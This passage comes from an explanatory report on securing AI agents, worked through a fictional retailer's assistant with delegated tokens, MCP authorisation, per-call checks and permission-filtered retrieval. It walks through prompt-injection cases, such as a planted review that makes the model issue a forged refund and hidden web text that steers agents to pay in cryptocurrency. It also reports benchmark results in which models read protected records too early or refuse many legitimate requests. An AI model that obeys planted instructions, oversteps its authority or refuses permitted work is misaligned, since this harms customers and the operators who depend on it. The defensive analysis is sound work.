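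The count has two problems. First, attacks rarely fit one category. Ravia assigns EchoLeak to three OWASP classes, so someone classifying a similar leak might reasonably count it as disclosure of sensitive information rather than injection. Second, many findings never reach a public database. SalesBleed has no number in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, and De Ceukelaire did not name most of the companies that paid him bounties.

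Other records make the threat look more real than it was. OWASP (2026) refers to real-world incidents, but a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not criminals have used them. EchoLeak, for example, has a catalogue number but no known victims. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers flaws that Capsule Security found in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The entry classes the flaws as "exploited in practice", although it describes researchers finding them and vendors patching them.

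A sceptic could fairly conclude from these cases that the threat is overrated. The injection attacks on Salesforce and Microsoft were demonstrations, while the large theft of customer data used stolen tokens. SRLabs' *AI Security* states that the easiest way into the AI deployments the firm has tested was an ordinary fault, such as a service account with too many permissions. In one test, the firm found working tokens that an online AI agent had exposed through a debugging setting, and those tokens gave access to the profiles in a directory of millions of employee accounts. As late as August 2026, Gerry of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Axios, for *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026), that people were going to start seeing attacks on agents.

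The sceptical case is stronger on past losses than on future ones. Criminals have begun to try prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such attacks become more worthwhile as more agents get permission to spend money. They are also easy to miss. EchoLeak's email, for example, could tell Copilot never to mention the email. A database that depends on victims noticing and reporting such attacks will undercount them by an unknown amount.

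SRLabs also accepts that injection can do damage, but only where a system combines access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It tests configuration and identity before the model. That order makes sense for the retailer whichever side is right about frequency, because a thief who stole the credentials for its orders account could do just as much damage.

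## How can a service tell who is calling and for whom its AI acts?

The fictional retailer's orders database receives the same request whether Priya, Colin or a thief with the orders account's password sent it. To tell them apart, the retailer has to authenticate callers with ordinary software, then send the result with each tool call by a route that the model cannot alter. Websites routinely authenticate callers, but the standards are less complete for delegation, in which a caller gives an AI system limited authority to act on their behalf.

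### Visitors, customers, applications and agents

When an anonymous visitor opens the chat window, the retailer learns an IP address and perhaps that the same browser has visited before, neither of which identifies a person. The assistant can still answer from help pages and reviews, which requires no access to orders.

A customer who signs in with a password or a passkey (a cryptographic key held on a phone or computer) has shown control of an account. This does not prove who is typing, since someone else in the household may know the password, but it is usually enough for the service to display the account's orders.

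Suppose the retailer also sells a price-comparison company access to its assistant, and the company's software connects with a key. The key does not identify the people using the company's website, so the software should get only what the company itself may see. If one of those people wants help with an order, that person has to authorise access to it separately.

Other organisations' agents are the hardest callers to identify. If Priya asks another company's shopping agent to return her kettle, the retailer needs to know which program is calling and whether Priya authorised it to make returns. The retailer can't rely on the agent's own claims for this, but Priya can confirm both by signing in on the retailer's website and granting the agent a token, much as the photo owner did for the printing service. Without that token, the retailer has no reason to treat the agent differently from an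 anonymous visitor.

### Keeping identity out of the conversation

Colin can type that he is Priya and add an order number from a parcel label he found in her recycling. Priya might type the same words, so no model could tell the two messages apart. De Ceukelaire's forged emails worked because software had already accepted the sender's claimed identity before the chatbot replied.

The retailer's website can identify Tom without relying on the model. When Tom signs in, the website starts a session, and his browser sends a secret session code with every chat message. The server looks up the code and finds customer 48213. It gives Tom's message to the model but keeps the customer number in its own memory, where nothing in the context can change it. When the model generates an order lookup, the call contains only an order number, and the server adds the customer number.

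A careless developer might instead give the lookup tool a "customer" field for the model to fill in. Anyone who could influence the model could then influence that field. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warn about a similar error with the reference numbers that tool servers use for things such as shopping baskets. A server must not accept a reference number as proof of identity. It should take the user's identity from a verified token and reject the number if it belongs to someone else.

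The context can still include Tom's name so that the model can greet him. If the name is wrong, the greeting will be awkward, but the tools won't be affected because they don't use it.

The server also has to clear the context when the identity changes. If Tom signs out on a shared computer and his sister signs in, an open chat may still contain his address. The model could repeat it to her without calling any tool, so even a perfect check on order lookups would not prevent this.

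A session shows only that someone signed in earlier, which is reasonable evidence for reading out a delivery date but weak for sending a refund to a new bank card. Before such an action, the website can ask Tom to use his passkey again, which security engineers call step-up authentication. The request should appear on the website's own page and show the new card, and the server should accept the approval for that card only.

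Asking Tom to type a one-time code into the chat would be worse, because the code would enter the AI's context. The recall note in the kettle review could then cause the AI to send the code to the attacker with the rest of the transcript. Fresh proof of identity also doesn't protect a customer who believes a false story and wants to approve the action.

### Stolen keys and open servers

All of this depends on callers keeping their credentials secret. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of collecting customers' exposed credentials from public websites, using them to reach its AI services and reselling the access. A stolen model key is valuable even if it opens no private data, because the thief can use the model at the key owner's expense. The lawsuit is evidence of a trade in stolen access, but it doesn't show how large that trade is.

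A tool server is a program that offers tools to models, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some run on the user's own computer, while remote ones accept connections over the internet. Researchers have counted servers that require no authentication. An attacker who can connect to one can call its tools directly, without having to trick a model.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 possible servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. When sent the message that normally opens an MCP connection, 7,973 replied correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

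Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one exposed a customer database that a real company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

*Exposed by Design*, a survey from August 2026, found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of the 380 used fixed tokens, so not all of them lacked authentication, although the tokens that the researchers reported as faults were often predictable or empty. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 69.5% of servers lacked OAuth. The samples are too different for the two figures to show a trend.

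The same survey counted 687 tools, across a larger group of 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. It identified them by their names and descriptions, so some may do less than they advertise. A tool that works as described would let anyone who can reach it control the machine much as if they were typing at it.

OAuth doesn't guarantee much if a server's operator sets it up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, they found flaws in dynamic registration, which lets a new program sign itself up without the operator's approval.

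In one of these flaws, an attacker registers a program and gives their own web address as the place to send the result of a sign-in. The victim follows a link from the attacker and signs in on the genuine page. The server then sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that gives access to the victim's account.

The 119 servers were not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers with open registration and had to exclude 316 deployments protected by strict company controls, so the result probably leaves out better-defended servers. They also did not take any real user's data, so they showed that the flaws existed without completing every attack.

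### Quotas for each identity

Once the retailer knows who is calling, it can limit how much each caller uses. Suppose each reply costs the retailer 2 pence and someone runs a script that sends ten messages a second. The script would send 864,000 messages in a day and cost the retailer £17,280. With a limit of 50 replies a day for each customer, one account could cost the retailer at most £1 a day.

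The number of messages is a poor measure of an agent's usage. The model runs again after each tool result, so a question that leads to 20 tool calls can cost about 20 times as much as a simple one. A limit on money or tokens avoids this problem. The retailer could also cap the number of tool calls per question.

For anonymous visitors, the quota has to be tied to something like an internet address, which an attacker can easily change. The retailer could cap anonymous visitors' total use, but an attacker could then use up the whole amount and shut out everyone else. A separate limit for signed-in customers would at least keep the assistant working for them.

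Quotas also slow model copying, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

If copying a model takes *N* questions and each account is limited to *q*, the attacker needs *N*/*q* accounts. A quota of 100 questions would have required 160,000 accounts for those 16 million exchanges. Whether that would have stopped anyone depends on how hard it is to open an account. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card makes each account more expensive, and the service can catch accounts that pass these checks by searching for groups that send related questions.

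The retailer rents its model, so copying of the model is mainly the supplier's concern. But the retailer holds a key to the supplier's service, and a spending limit on that key would cap what a thief could charge to it.

### IBM's 97% figure

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. Companies selling access controls often cite this figure, but the survey's design can't show that missing controls cause such breaches.

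The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13%, or about 78, reported a breach involving their AI models or applications. The 97% is a share of that group only, about 76 organisations, and not of all companies or all data breaches.

To find out whether missing controls made an AI breach more likely, a researcher would need to know how many of the other organisations lacked them too. Two invented answers, which ignore the organisations that didn't know whether they had had an AI breach, show how much this matters:

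| Share of the other 522 organisations lacking the controls | AI breaches among those without controls | AI breaches among those with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 76 of 582 (13%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 80% | 76 of 494 (15%) | 2 of 106 (2%) |

The 97% figure is the same in both cases. In the first, the controls would have made almost no difference, while in the second, organisations without them would have had AI breaches about eight times as often.

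Even the second result would not establish a cause. A company that neglects access controls may also neglect updates and staff training. Whether controls are "proper" is a judgement, and managers who have just had a breach are likely to judge their own controls harshly. IBM's sample also contains no organisations that avoided a breach, where effective controls should be most common.

The figure shows that nearly all of these 78 victims saw a weakness in how they had controlled access, but the way attacks such as the Drift theft worked is better evidence for stronger controls. In that theft, investigators could trace what the stolen tokens had given access to.

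### Exchanging a customer's token

After the website has identified Tom, the orders service still needs this information from the assistant. The assistant could use the broad orders account, which hides Tom's identity, or present Tom's own token, which hides the assistant's. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how a program exchanges one token for another that can identify both the customer and the agent acting for him.

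The standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the assistant impersonates Tom, the orders service cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and uses some of Tom's rights as his representative.

At the retailer, the exchange would take five steps:

1. Tom signs in. The retailer's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, gives the website a token for him.
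2. Tom asks where his kettle is, and the model generates an order lookup.
3. The software around the model sends the authorisation server two tokens. One identifies Tom as the subject, and the other identifies the assistant as the actor. The request also specifies the orders service and permission to read.
4. The authorisation server verifies both tokens and checks that this assistant may act for Tom. It then issues a new token.
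5. The software sends the new token to the orders service with the lookup. The service verifies it and can then compare Tom's identity with the owner of the order.

The new token is a short record with a digital signature, so the orders service can detect any alteration. Its main fields might be:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | customer-48213 | Tom, whose authority the agent is using |
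| `act.sub` | website-assistant | The agent that is acting for him |
| `client_id` | retailer-website | The registered application that requested the token |
| `aud` | orders-service | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | orders:read | Permission to read orders, but not to refund them |
| `exp` | 14:05 | The time after which the token no longer works |

The model receives neither Tom's token nor the new one, so planted text cannot make it output either. If the model sends a request for Priya's order during Tom's chat, the request still arrives with Tom's customer number.

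An authorisation server can also add a `may_act` field to Tom's original token to specify which program may act on his behalf. If a different program obtained the token and tried to exchange it, a server that enforced the field would reject the request.

If the assistant passed the job to a returns agent, a second exchange could record the returns agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the customer and the current actor, and treat the record of earlier actors as informational. An auditor could trace the chain of actors afterwards, but an ordinary service would not refuse a request because an unsuitable agent had handled it two steps earlier.

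The fields are also less uniform in practice than this example suggests. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. His draft, which began as an individual proposal, separates three identities that software often treats as one: `client_id` identifies the registered application, `sub` identifies the principal who authorises the action, and `act.sub` identifies whoever carries it out. One application may run several agents, so its registration alone doesn't show which of them made a request.

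Token exchange, like other checks on whose order it is, protects Priya from Colin. It does not protect Tom from the kettle review, because the token does not show why the assistant made the request.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many organisations will meet these ideas through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The latest specification on the project's list of announcements dates from 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

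The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a server's operator leave out authorisation, which helps to explain the open servers. The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers because developers mostly used it on their own computers. Zhou and colleagues describe how later versions added OAuth and then a check on which server a token was meant for.

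A remote server that uses authorisation directs any caller without a token to an authorisation server, where the user signs in and approves the access. The caller then sends the resulting token with every request. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol from Anthropic, compares the authorisation server to a passport office, which establishes who someone is and what they may have, and the tool server to a bouncer, who still decides whether to let them in.

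The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a caller to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. It also forbids the server to pass the caller's token on to another service.

Suppose the assistant uses a courier's MCP server to track parcels, and that server gets its data from a separate warehouse company. Forwarding the assistant's token to the warehouse would be convenient, but it would cause several problems:

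- The warehouse could use the token to call the courier's server as though it were the retailer's assistant. If criminals broke into the warehouse, so could they.
- The warehouse's records might attribute the request to the assistant and omit the courier that actually sent it, which would mislead anyone investigating an incident.
- If callers could use the same token directly at the warehouse, they could avoid the courier's limits on how many requests they make.

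The courier's server must instead get a second token from the warehouse's own authorisation server. The courier then acts as a service to the retailer and a customer of the warehouse. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 had a similar arrangement with an outside service.

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes how a server can become another confused deputy when it uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its callers. A user approves that identity once, and the outside service stores a cookie to record the approval. An attacker then registers a new program with the server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker receives a code for the user's account. To prevent this, the server must record each user's consent separately for each calling program.

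MCP also lets a caller add permissions during a session. If a token lacks the permission a tool needs, the server's reply can specify what is missing, and the caller can ask for a new token. The new request combines the missing permission with all the earlier ones, so the caller keeps the access it needs for other work. This spares users repeated approvals, but it lets permissions accumulate. An agent that gained permission to issue a refund may still have it an hour later, when it reads a customer review containing a prompt injection. MCP leaves it to the developer to narrow the token again.

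### Proving which program is calling

In the token exchange, the assistant has to prove its own identity as well as Tom's. It could use a stored password, but passwords leak from configuration files and code. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) instead gives a running program, which engineers call a workload, a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks features of the program and the machine before issuing credentials, which it then replaces automatically. Booth and colleagues list both among the standards that NIST may use to identify agents.

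An organisation can also bind an access token to the workload's private key. The service then requires proof that the caller holds that key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This might have stopped the Drift attacker from using the stolen tokens, unless the attacker had also taken the keys or gained control of the machines that held them.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested this condition in a program they built to issue and check agents' credentials. The program withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's workload identity. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so delay is a poor reason to omit the checks, but an organisation still has to run and protect another system.

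A workload identity does not show that the model is behaving properly. The retailer's assistant is still the genuine assistant on the correct machine while it follows the recall note, so SPIRE will renew its credentials as usual. SPIFFE also does not separate customers. One program may handle Tom's and Priya's chats with the same workload identity, so it needs a delegated token for each customer.

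### Taking access away

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. With five-minute tokens, the delay is at most five minutes. A service can instead check each token with the issuer, but then the issuer must be available for every request.

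MCP recommends short-lived access tokens. To save Tom from signing in again whenever one expires, the application holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. For programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as those on users' own computers, MCP requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the genuine program both present the same refresh token, the second use is a sign that it may have been stolen.

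Under the token exchange standard, cancelling Tom's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that programs have obtained with it. If an authorisation server checks only a token's signature and expiry, an agent could also exchange a cancelled token for a fresh one. The retailer's server would have to check for cancellation at every exchange and avoid giving the new token a later expiry than the old one.

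To retire an agent permanently, an organisation has to remove its identity from every system that recognises it. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems. A recent MCP extension lets a company manage employees' access to tool servers through its existing login system. These mechanisms don't help until someone notices a theft. In the Drift case, the attacker used the tokens for 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them.

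### Gaps between agents

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined how well three popular kits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the MCP authorisation rules control authority when one agent passes work to another. By default, none of the kits met any of Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements. None claims to be an authorisation system, so the developer has to add one. A developer who assumes that the kit already includes it will leave the agent unconfined.

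They then read the specifications of nine standards, three of which bear directly on the retailer's design:

| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE and SPIRE | MCP authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's authority to a person's grant | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ensure that authority only narrows when passed on | Partly | No | No |
| Make a stolen token useless to other programs | No | Yes | Partly |
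| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Yes | Partly or no |
| Make revocation reach every service promptly | No | Partly | Partly or no |
| Keep a record that reveals tampering | Partly | No | Partly or no |
| Decide on access outside the model | No | No | Partly |

Entries read "partly or no" where two of the paper's tables rate MCP differently. The ratings depend on how the researchers read the specifications, and their employer sells a product to fill the gaps. The researchers ran a scripted test only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two kits.

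Each of the nine standards meets some of the requirements, but none meets them all, and this broad finding is still easy to check against the standards themselves. Macaroons and Biscuit, two kinds of token descended from the capabilities that Hardy favoured, let any holder add restrictions but never remove them. SPIFFE can tie a credential to one program. No standard yet specifies a token that grants less access at each handover, works only for the receiving agent, expires soon, and goes to a checkpoint outside the model.

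The retailer has one agent and no sub-agents, so it can manage with token exchange and short expiry times. A company whose agents pass work from one to the next would have to build the missing combination itself or buy one.

### NIST's plans and the outside agent

NIST has begun work on guidance with a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Much of the paper consists of questions to industry, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval. Another concerns an agent that combines data from several sources when the user may not be entitled to see the combined answer. The proposed project would also track where prompts and other inputs came from, which ordinary access tokens don't record.

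The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST still describes its demonstration project as planned. Meanwhile, it has published two posts on the subject, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September it also finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

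NIST's first effort concentrates on agents inside enterprises, so it leaves out the shopping agent that Priya sends to return her kettle.

A retailer's customer, Priya, might ask an AI agent run by another company to return one of her orders. With OAuth, the retailer can already ask Priya to approve the agent on the retailer's sign-in page, then issue a token that permits returns on her orders and nothing else. The retailer would then know whose account the agent was using and which registered application had requested the token. But because it doesn't run the agent, it could not see whether a return request came from Priya or from text the agent had read on a discount-code website.

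## What should be checked before the AI reads a record or takes an action?

A delegated token shows the retailer's orders service that the assistant is acting for Tom, but not whether a 50-pound refund on a particular order should go ahead. Deciding that requires per-call authorisation, in which software outside the model checks each tool call, including its values, before running it. Reading a record also needs a check, because anything that enters the context can influence what the model does next.

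### Offering a tool and authorising a call

A developer chooses in advance which tools a model can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. The retailer's assistant has no tool for changing prices, so an injection cannot make it change one. Developers usually also specify a type for each value, so the refund tool would reject a word entered as an amount. But a 50-pound refund on a stranger's order uses an available tool and values of the right types. If the software runs it without a further check, the authorisation decision is left to the model.

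In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public code to see whether the software compares the actual values in a model's tool call with a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if they don't match.

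All three toolkits limit which tools or actions the model can use, but by default none checks the values the model supplies. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the types, and runs it. A developer can attach functions that observe each call, but their results don't stop it. LlamaIndex works similarly, and if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it returns an error message to the model without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

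Mellafe Zuvic also gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a simulated shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit is one person's review of public code, and later versions may differ. It did not cover any checks on Stripe's own servers. Because these toolkits leave authorisation to the developer, Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe the missing checks as vulnerabilities. The audit doesn't estimate how many developers have added their own checks.

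### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It uses no language model and makes its decision in five steps:

1. **Scope.** It looks for the tool in the operator's policy and refuses the call if the tool isn't there.
2. **Authorisation.** It compares sensitive values, such as an account or a customer, with a list of permitted ones.
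3. **Money.** It requires the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** For actions that must not happen twice, it requires a unique key from trusted software, so that a repeated call doesn't pay again.
5. **Default denial.** It allows the call only if every earlier step succeeded, and treats any error as a refusal.

The third step accepts an amount only if it is in range, which rules out the special value "not a number". An earlier version refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let calls with that value through because "not a number" is not greater than anything.

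ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed attacks, which included lookalike letters, invisible characters and altered tool names. The model GLM-5.2 then attacked it for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. The model also produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

These tests are too small to prove much. Even if the samples were random, no failures in 48, 29 and 10 trials would be compatible with true failure rates of about 6%, 10% and 26%. The samples were not random, because the person who wrote ScopeGate also wrote the fixed attacks. The evidence is weakest for legitimate calls, which had only 10 trials, and a check that turned away a quarter of honest customers would be useless.

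An engineer can read the code that compares an account number with a list, which is a better reason to trust this kind of check. Mistakes are more likely in the list, or in a tool that someone connected without the check. ScopeGate also doesn't keep a running total, so the retailer would need another rule to stop a long series of 50-pound refunds.

### A forged refund

Suppose the retailer adds per-call authorisation. An attacker who has placed order 77120 posts a kettle review containing a fake staff note. According to the note, the assistant must refund 50 pounds on that order before discussing the kettle. Tom, customer 48213, asks whether the kettle is noisy.

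1. The review search returns the planted review, and the software records that a customer wrote it.
2. The model follows the note and generates a refund call for order 77120 and 50 pounds.
3. The software holds the call and adds Tom's customer number, which it takes from his session.
4. The check finds the refund tool in the assistant's policy and continues.
5. The check looks up order 77120, finds that it belongs to a different customer, and refuses the call.
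6. The software tells the model that the refund failed and writes a log entry. The model answers Tom's question about the noise.

The check did not need to recognise the review as malicious. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about a calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The salary lookup and the email both fail because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar.

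If the planted note had asked for a refund on Tom's own order, the ownership check would have allowed the refund. The retailer could also require a courier's record of the returned parcel, or ask Tom to confirm the refund on its website.

The result also depends on where the check runs. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model can use information about the conversation but misses calls that reach a tool by another route. A check inside the orders service catches every call to that service but normally receives no information about the review. They recommend checks in both places. The orders service should check whether the customer owns the order, because this requires only the customer's token and the order.

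### What the log must record

A log entry for the forged refund might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Customer 48213, signed in at 13:58 |
| Agent | Website assistant, with its software version |
| Request | A question about the kettle's noise |
| Text read before the call | Review 90412, by another customer |
| Proposed call | Refund of 50 pounds on order 77120 |
| Authority | Refunds on customer 48213's own orders |
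| Decision | Refused at 14:02 because another customer owns the order |
| Result | No payment |

An ordinary database log might record only the agent and its call. Surapani and colleagues want the log to also link each call to the person's request, the authority behind the call, the rule that decided it and the content that came before it. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They treat industry surveys like this one as indicative only.

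The person field could mislead an investigator here, because Tom never asked for a refund. The review number points to the real source, but it shows only that the model had read the review, not that the review caused the call.

David C advises organisations to look at failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A single refusal may be a model's mistake, but ten after the same review would be a good reason to remove that review.

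An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to erase evidence from its log. One protection is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. Access to the log also needs to be limited, since it can contain customers' questions and personal data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording the user, query and document for every retrieval, but warns that logs can leak sensitive data to administrators and outside observers.

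### When reading is itself the violation

An AI can prevent a loss by refusing a refund, but once it has read a confidential record, refusing to act on it does not undo the reading. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether models establish permission before opening protected records. Each of its 100 main tasks had two versions with different facts in the company's records.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's bank details only if the recipient has passed verification, but the tools run whatever the agent requests. In one version the recipient has passed, so the agent should pay, and in the other the recipient has failed, so the agent should refuse without opening the bank details.

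The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly 59.8% of the time. In the unauthorised versions, 78.3% of violations were premature reads, and 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the model had gathered enough evidence. In a premature read, an agent might fetch the bank details together with the policy, before seeing that verification had failed, and then correctly refuse to pay.

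Some models also allowed too much, while others refused too much. The two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of unauthorised cases. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did this, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. Zhao and Lin chose the tasks partly by testing models on them, so these rates are not estimates of how often models would fail in ordinary office work.

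On 12 tasks from a separate set, the models were told which checks to make, but not what the results would be. Success rates rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2% for all four models tested. Developers can add such an instruction with little effort, but the model can still ignore it. *SudoBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, includes a condition in which the surrounding software blocks unauthorised calls. Because the model cannot carry out forbidden actions, this condition tests only whether it completes the permitted ones.

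### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Suppose the retailer builds a second assistant, this one for staff, that searches help pages, supplier contracts and personnel files. A shop worker asks about faulty kettles, and the closest match is a confidential contract with the manufacturer. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that a passage's relevance to a question doesn't give the person asking permission to read it. The application chooses which passages to add to the context, so it has to check whether the worker may read them.

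OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide to an open-source permissions system, describes two ways to check a worker's permissions before the model receives any documents. Software can list the documents the worker may read and search only those, or it can search everything, check each result and discard the forbidden ones.

Searching before checking permissions can leave the model with too few passages. If the software fetches five passages and the worker may read only one, the model gets just that one, even if the collection holds other useful documents the worker may read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) explain in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that such systems must fetch extra results to compensate. However, searching first can be more efficient when the user has access to most of the collection.

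*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own, because the database has already released the forbidden passage and only the filter keeps it from the model. The alternatives are to attach permissions to each passage and apply them during the search, or to keep the most sensitive documents in a separate store. Attached permissions must be kept accurate, and a single policy change may mean updating every passage.

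*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of these defences, cites a test in which searching before checking permissions exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. Those passages did not necessarily appear in the final answers. The survey also describes an AI filter that inferred each user's role. It scored 0.89 on a combined measure of wrong refusals and wrong approvals, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

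Business databases need finer checks than document collections. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes separate permissions for particular customers or companies, business areas, and individual fields. The system has to check these permissions before it asks the user to clarify an ambiguous name, because a question such as "Which of these two companies do you mean?" could reveal a confidential client.

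The same approach works for memory. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) studies an assistant that talks to its owner and to other people. The software labels each memory with its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it. A memory may enter the context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to its audience. If the software combines several memories into one summary, only people who belong to the audience of every one of those memories may see it.

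In 10,000 simulated histories, the rule kept forbidden memories out of all 200,000 contexts, while searching by relevance alone put them into 82% of contexts. The rule guarantees this result if the labels and identities are correct, so its effect on usefulness is more informative. The share of relevant, permitted memories among the first five results was 30 percentage points higher than with relevance alone, because forbidden memories no longer took up places.

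### Why filtering the answer is weaker

Some systems let the model read everything, then remove secrets from its answer. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives an example of how this fails. A user who is allowed to see Alice's salary but not Charlie's asks for Alice's salary if Charlie earns over $100,000, or zero otherwise. If the reply contains Alice's salary, the user learns that Charlie earns over $100,000. The filter misses this because the reply contains only a number the user is allowed to see. A database that applied the user's permissions would not have given Charlie's salary to the model.

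An answer filter also misses information that leaves through a tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested agents with protected information in their contexts and found that they put it into calls to permitted tools. Stronger privacy instructions reduced the disclosure rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Per-call authorisation can help by checking the values in those calls. It works well for an email address, which software can compare with a list, but poorly for a secret the model has reworded in the body of a message.

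### Permitted fragments and forbidden conclusions

Sometimes the AI is permitted to read every record, but the records together reveal something private. Security researchers call this aggregation. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the employee's manager in a report that the employee may be looking for a new job.

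No attacker took part, and the employee had permission to see each piece of information. Qiao and colleagues count a case as aggregation when the conclusion is sensitive and no single tool result supports it, but two or more results together do. They built 1,000 such cases and tested six models, which completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. All the cases were artificial and designed to contain this risk, so the rate doesn't show how often such disclosure happens in real use.

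Removing tools would not have solved the problem, because each fragment came in a result that also contained something the task needed. Returning fewer fields might help in some cases. For example, the expense report needs the restaurant's name and the amount but may not need the guest's employer. Instructions to protect privacy raised a combined score for completion and privacy by only about 3.4 points out of 100. Additional training raised it by 16.2 points on a separate set of cases.

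Attackers can also exploit aggregation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The paper describes the general problem as deciding whether a user who may read records *d*₁ to *d*ⱼ may also have *r* = *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ⱼ), the result of a model combining them. This problem remains unsolved in general. Permissions on the separate records aren't enough to decide it, and nobody can fully specify what *f* does when it is a neural network.

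### Dropping privileges after reading

David C passed on a stricter rule for untrusted text, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. In his example, an organisation wouldn't give a random outsider privileged tools, so it shouldn't give them to a model processing that outsider's email.

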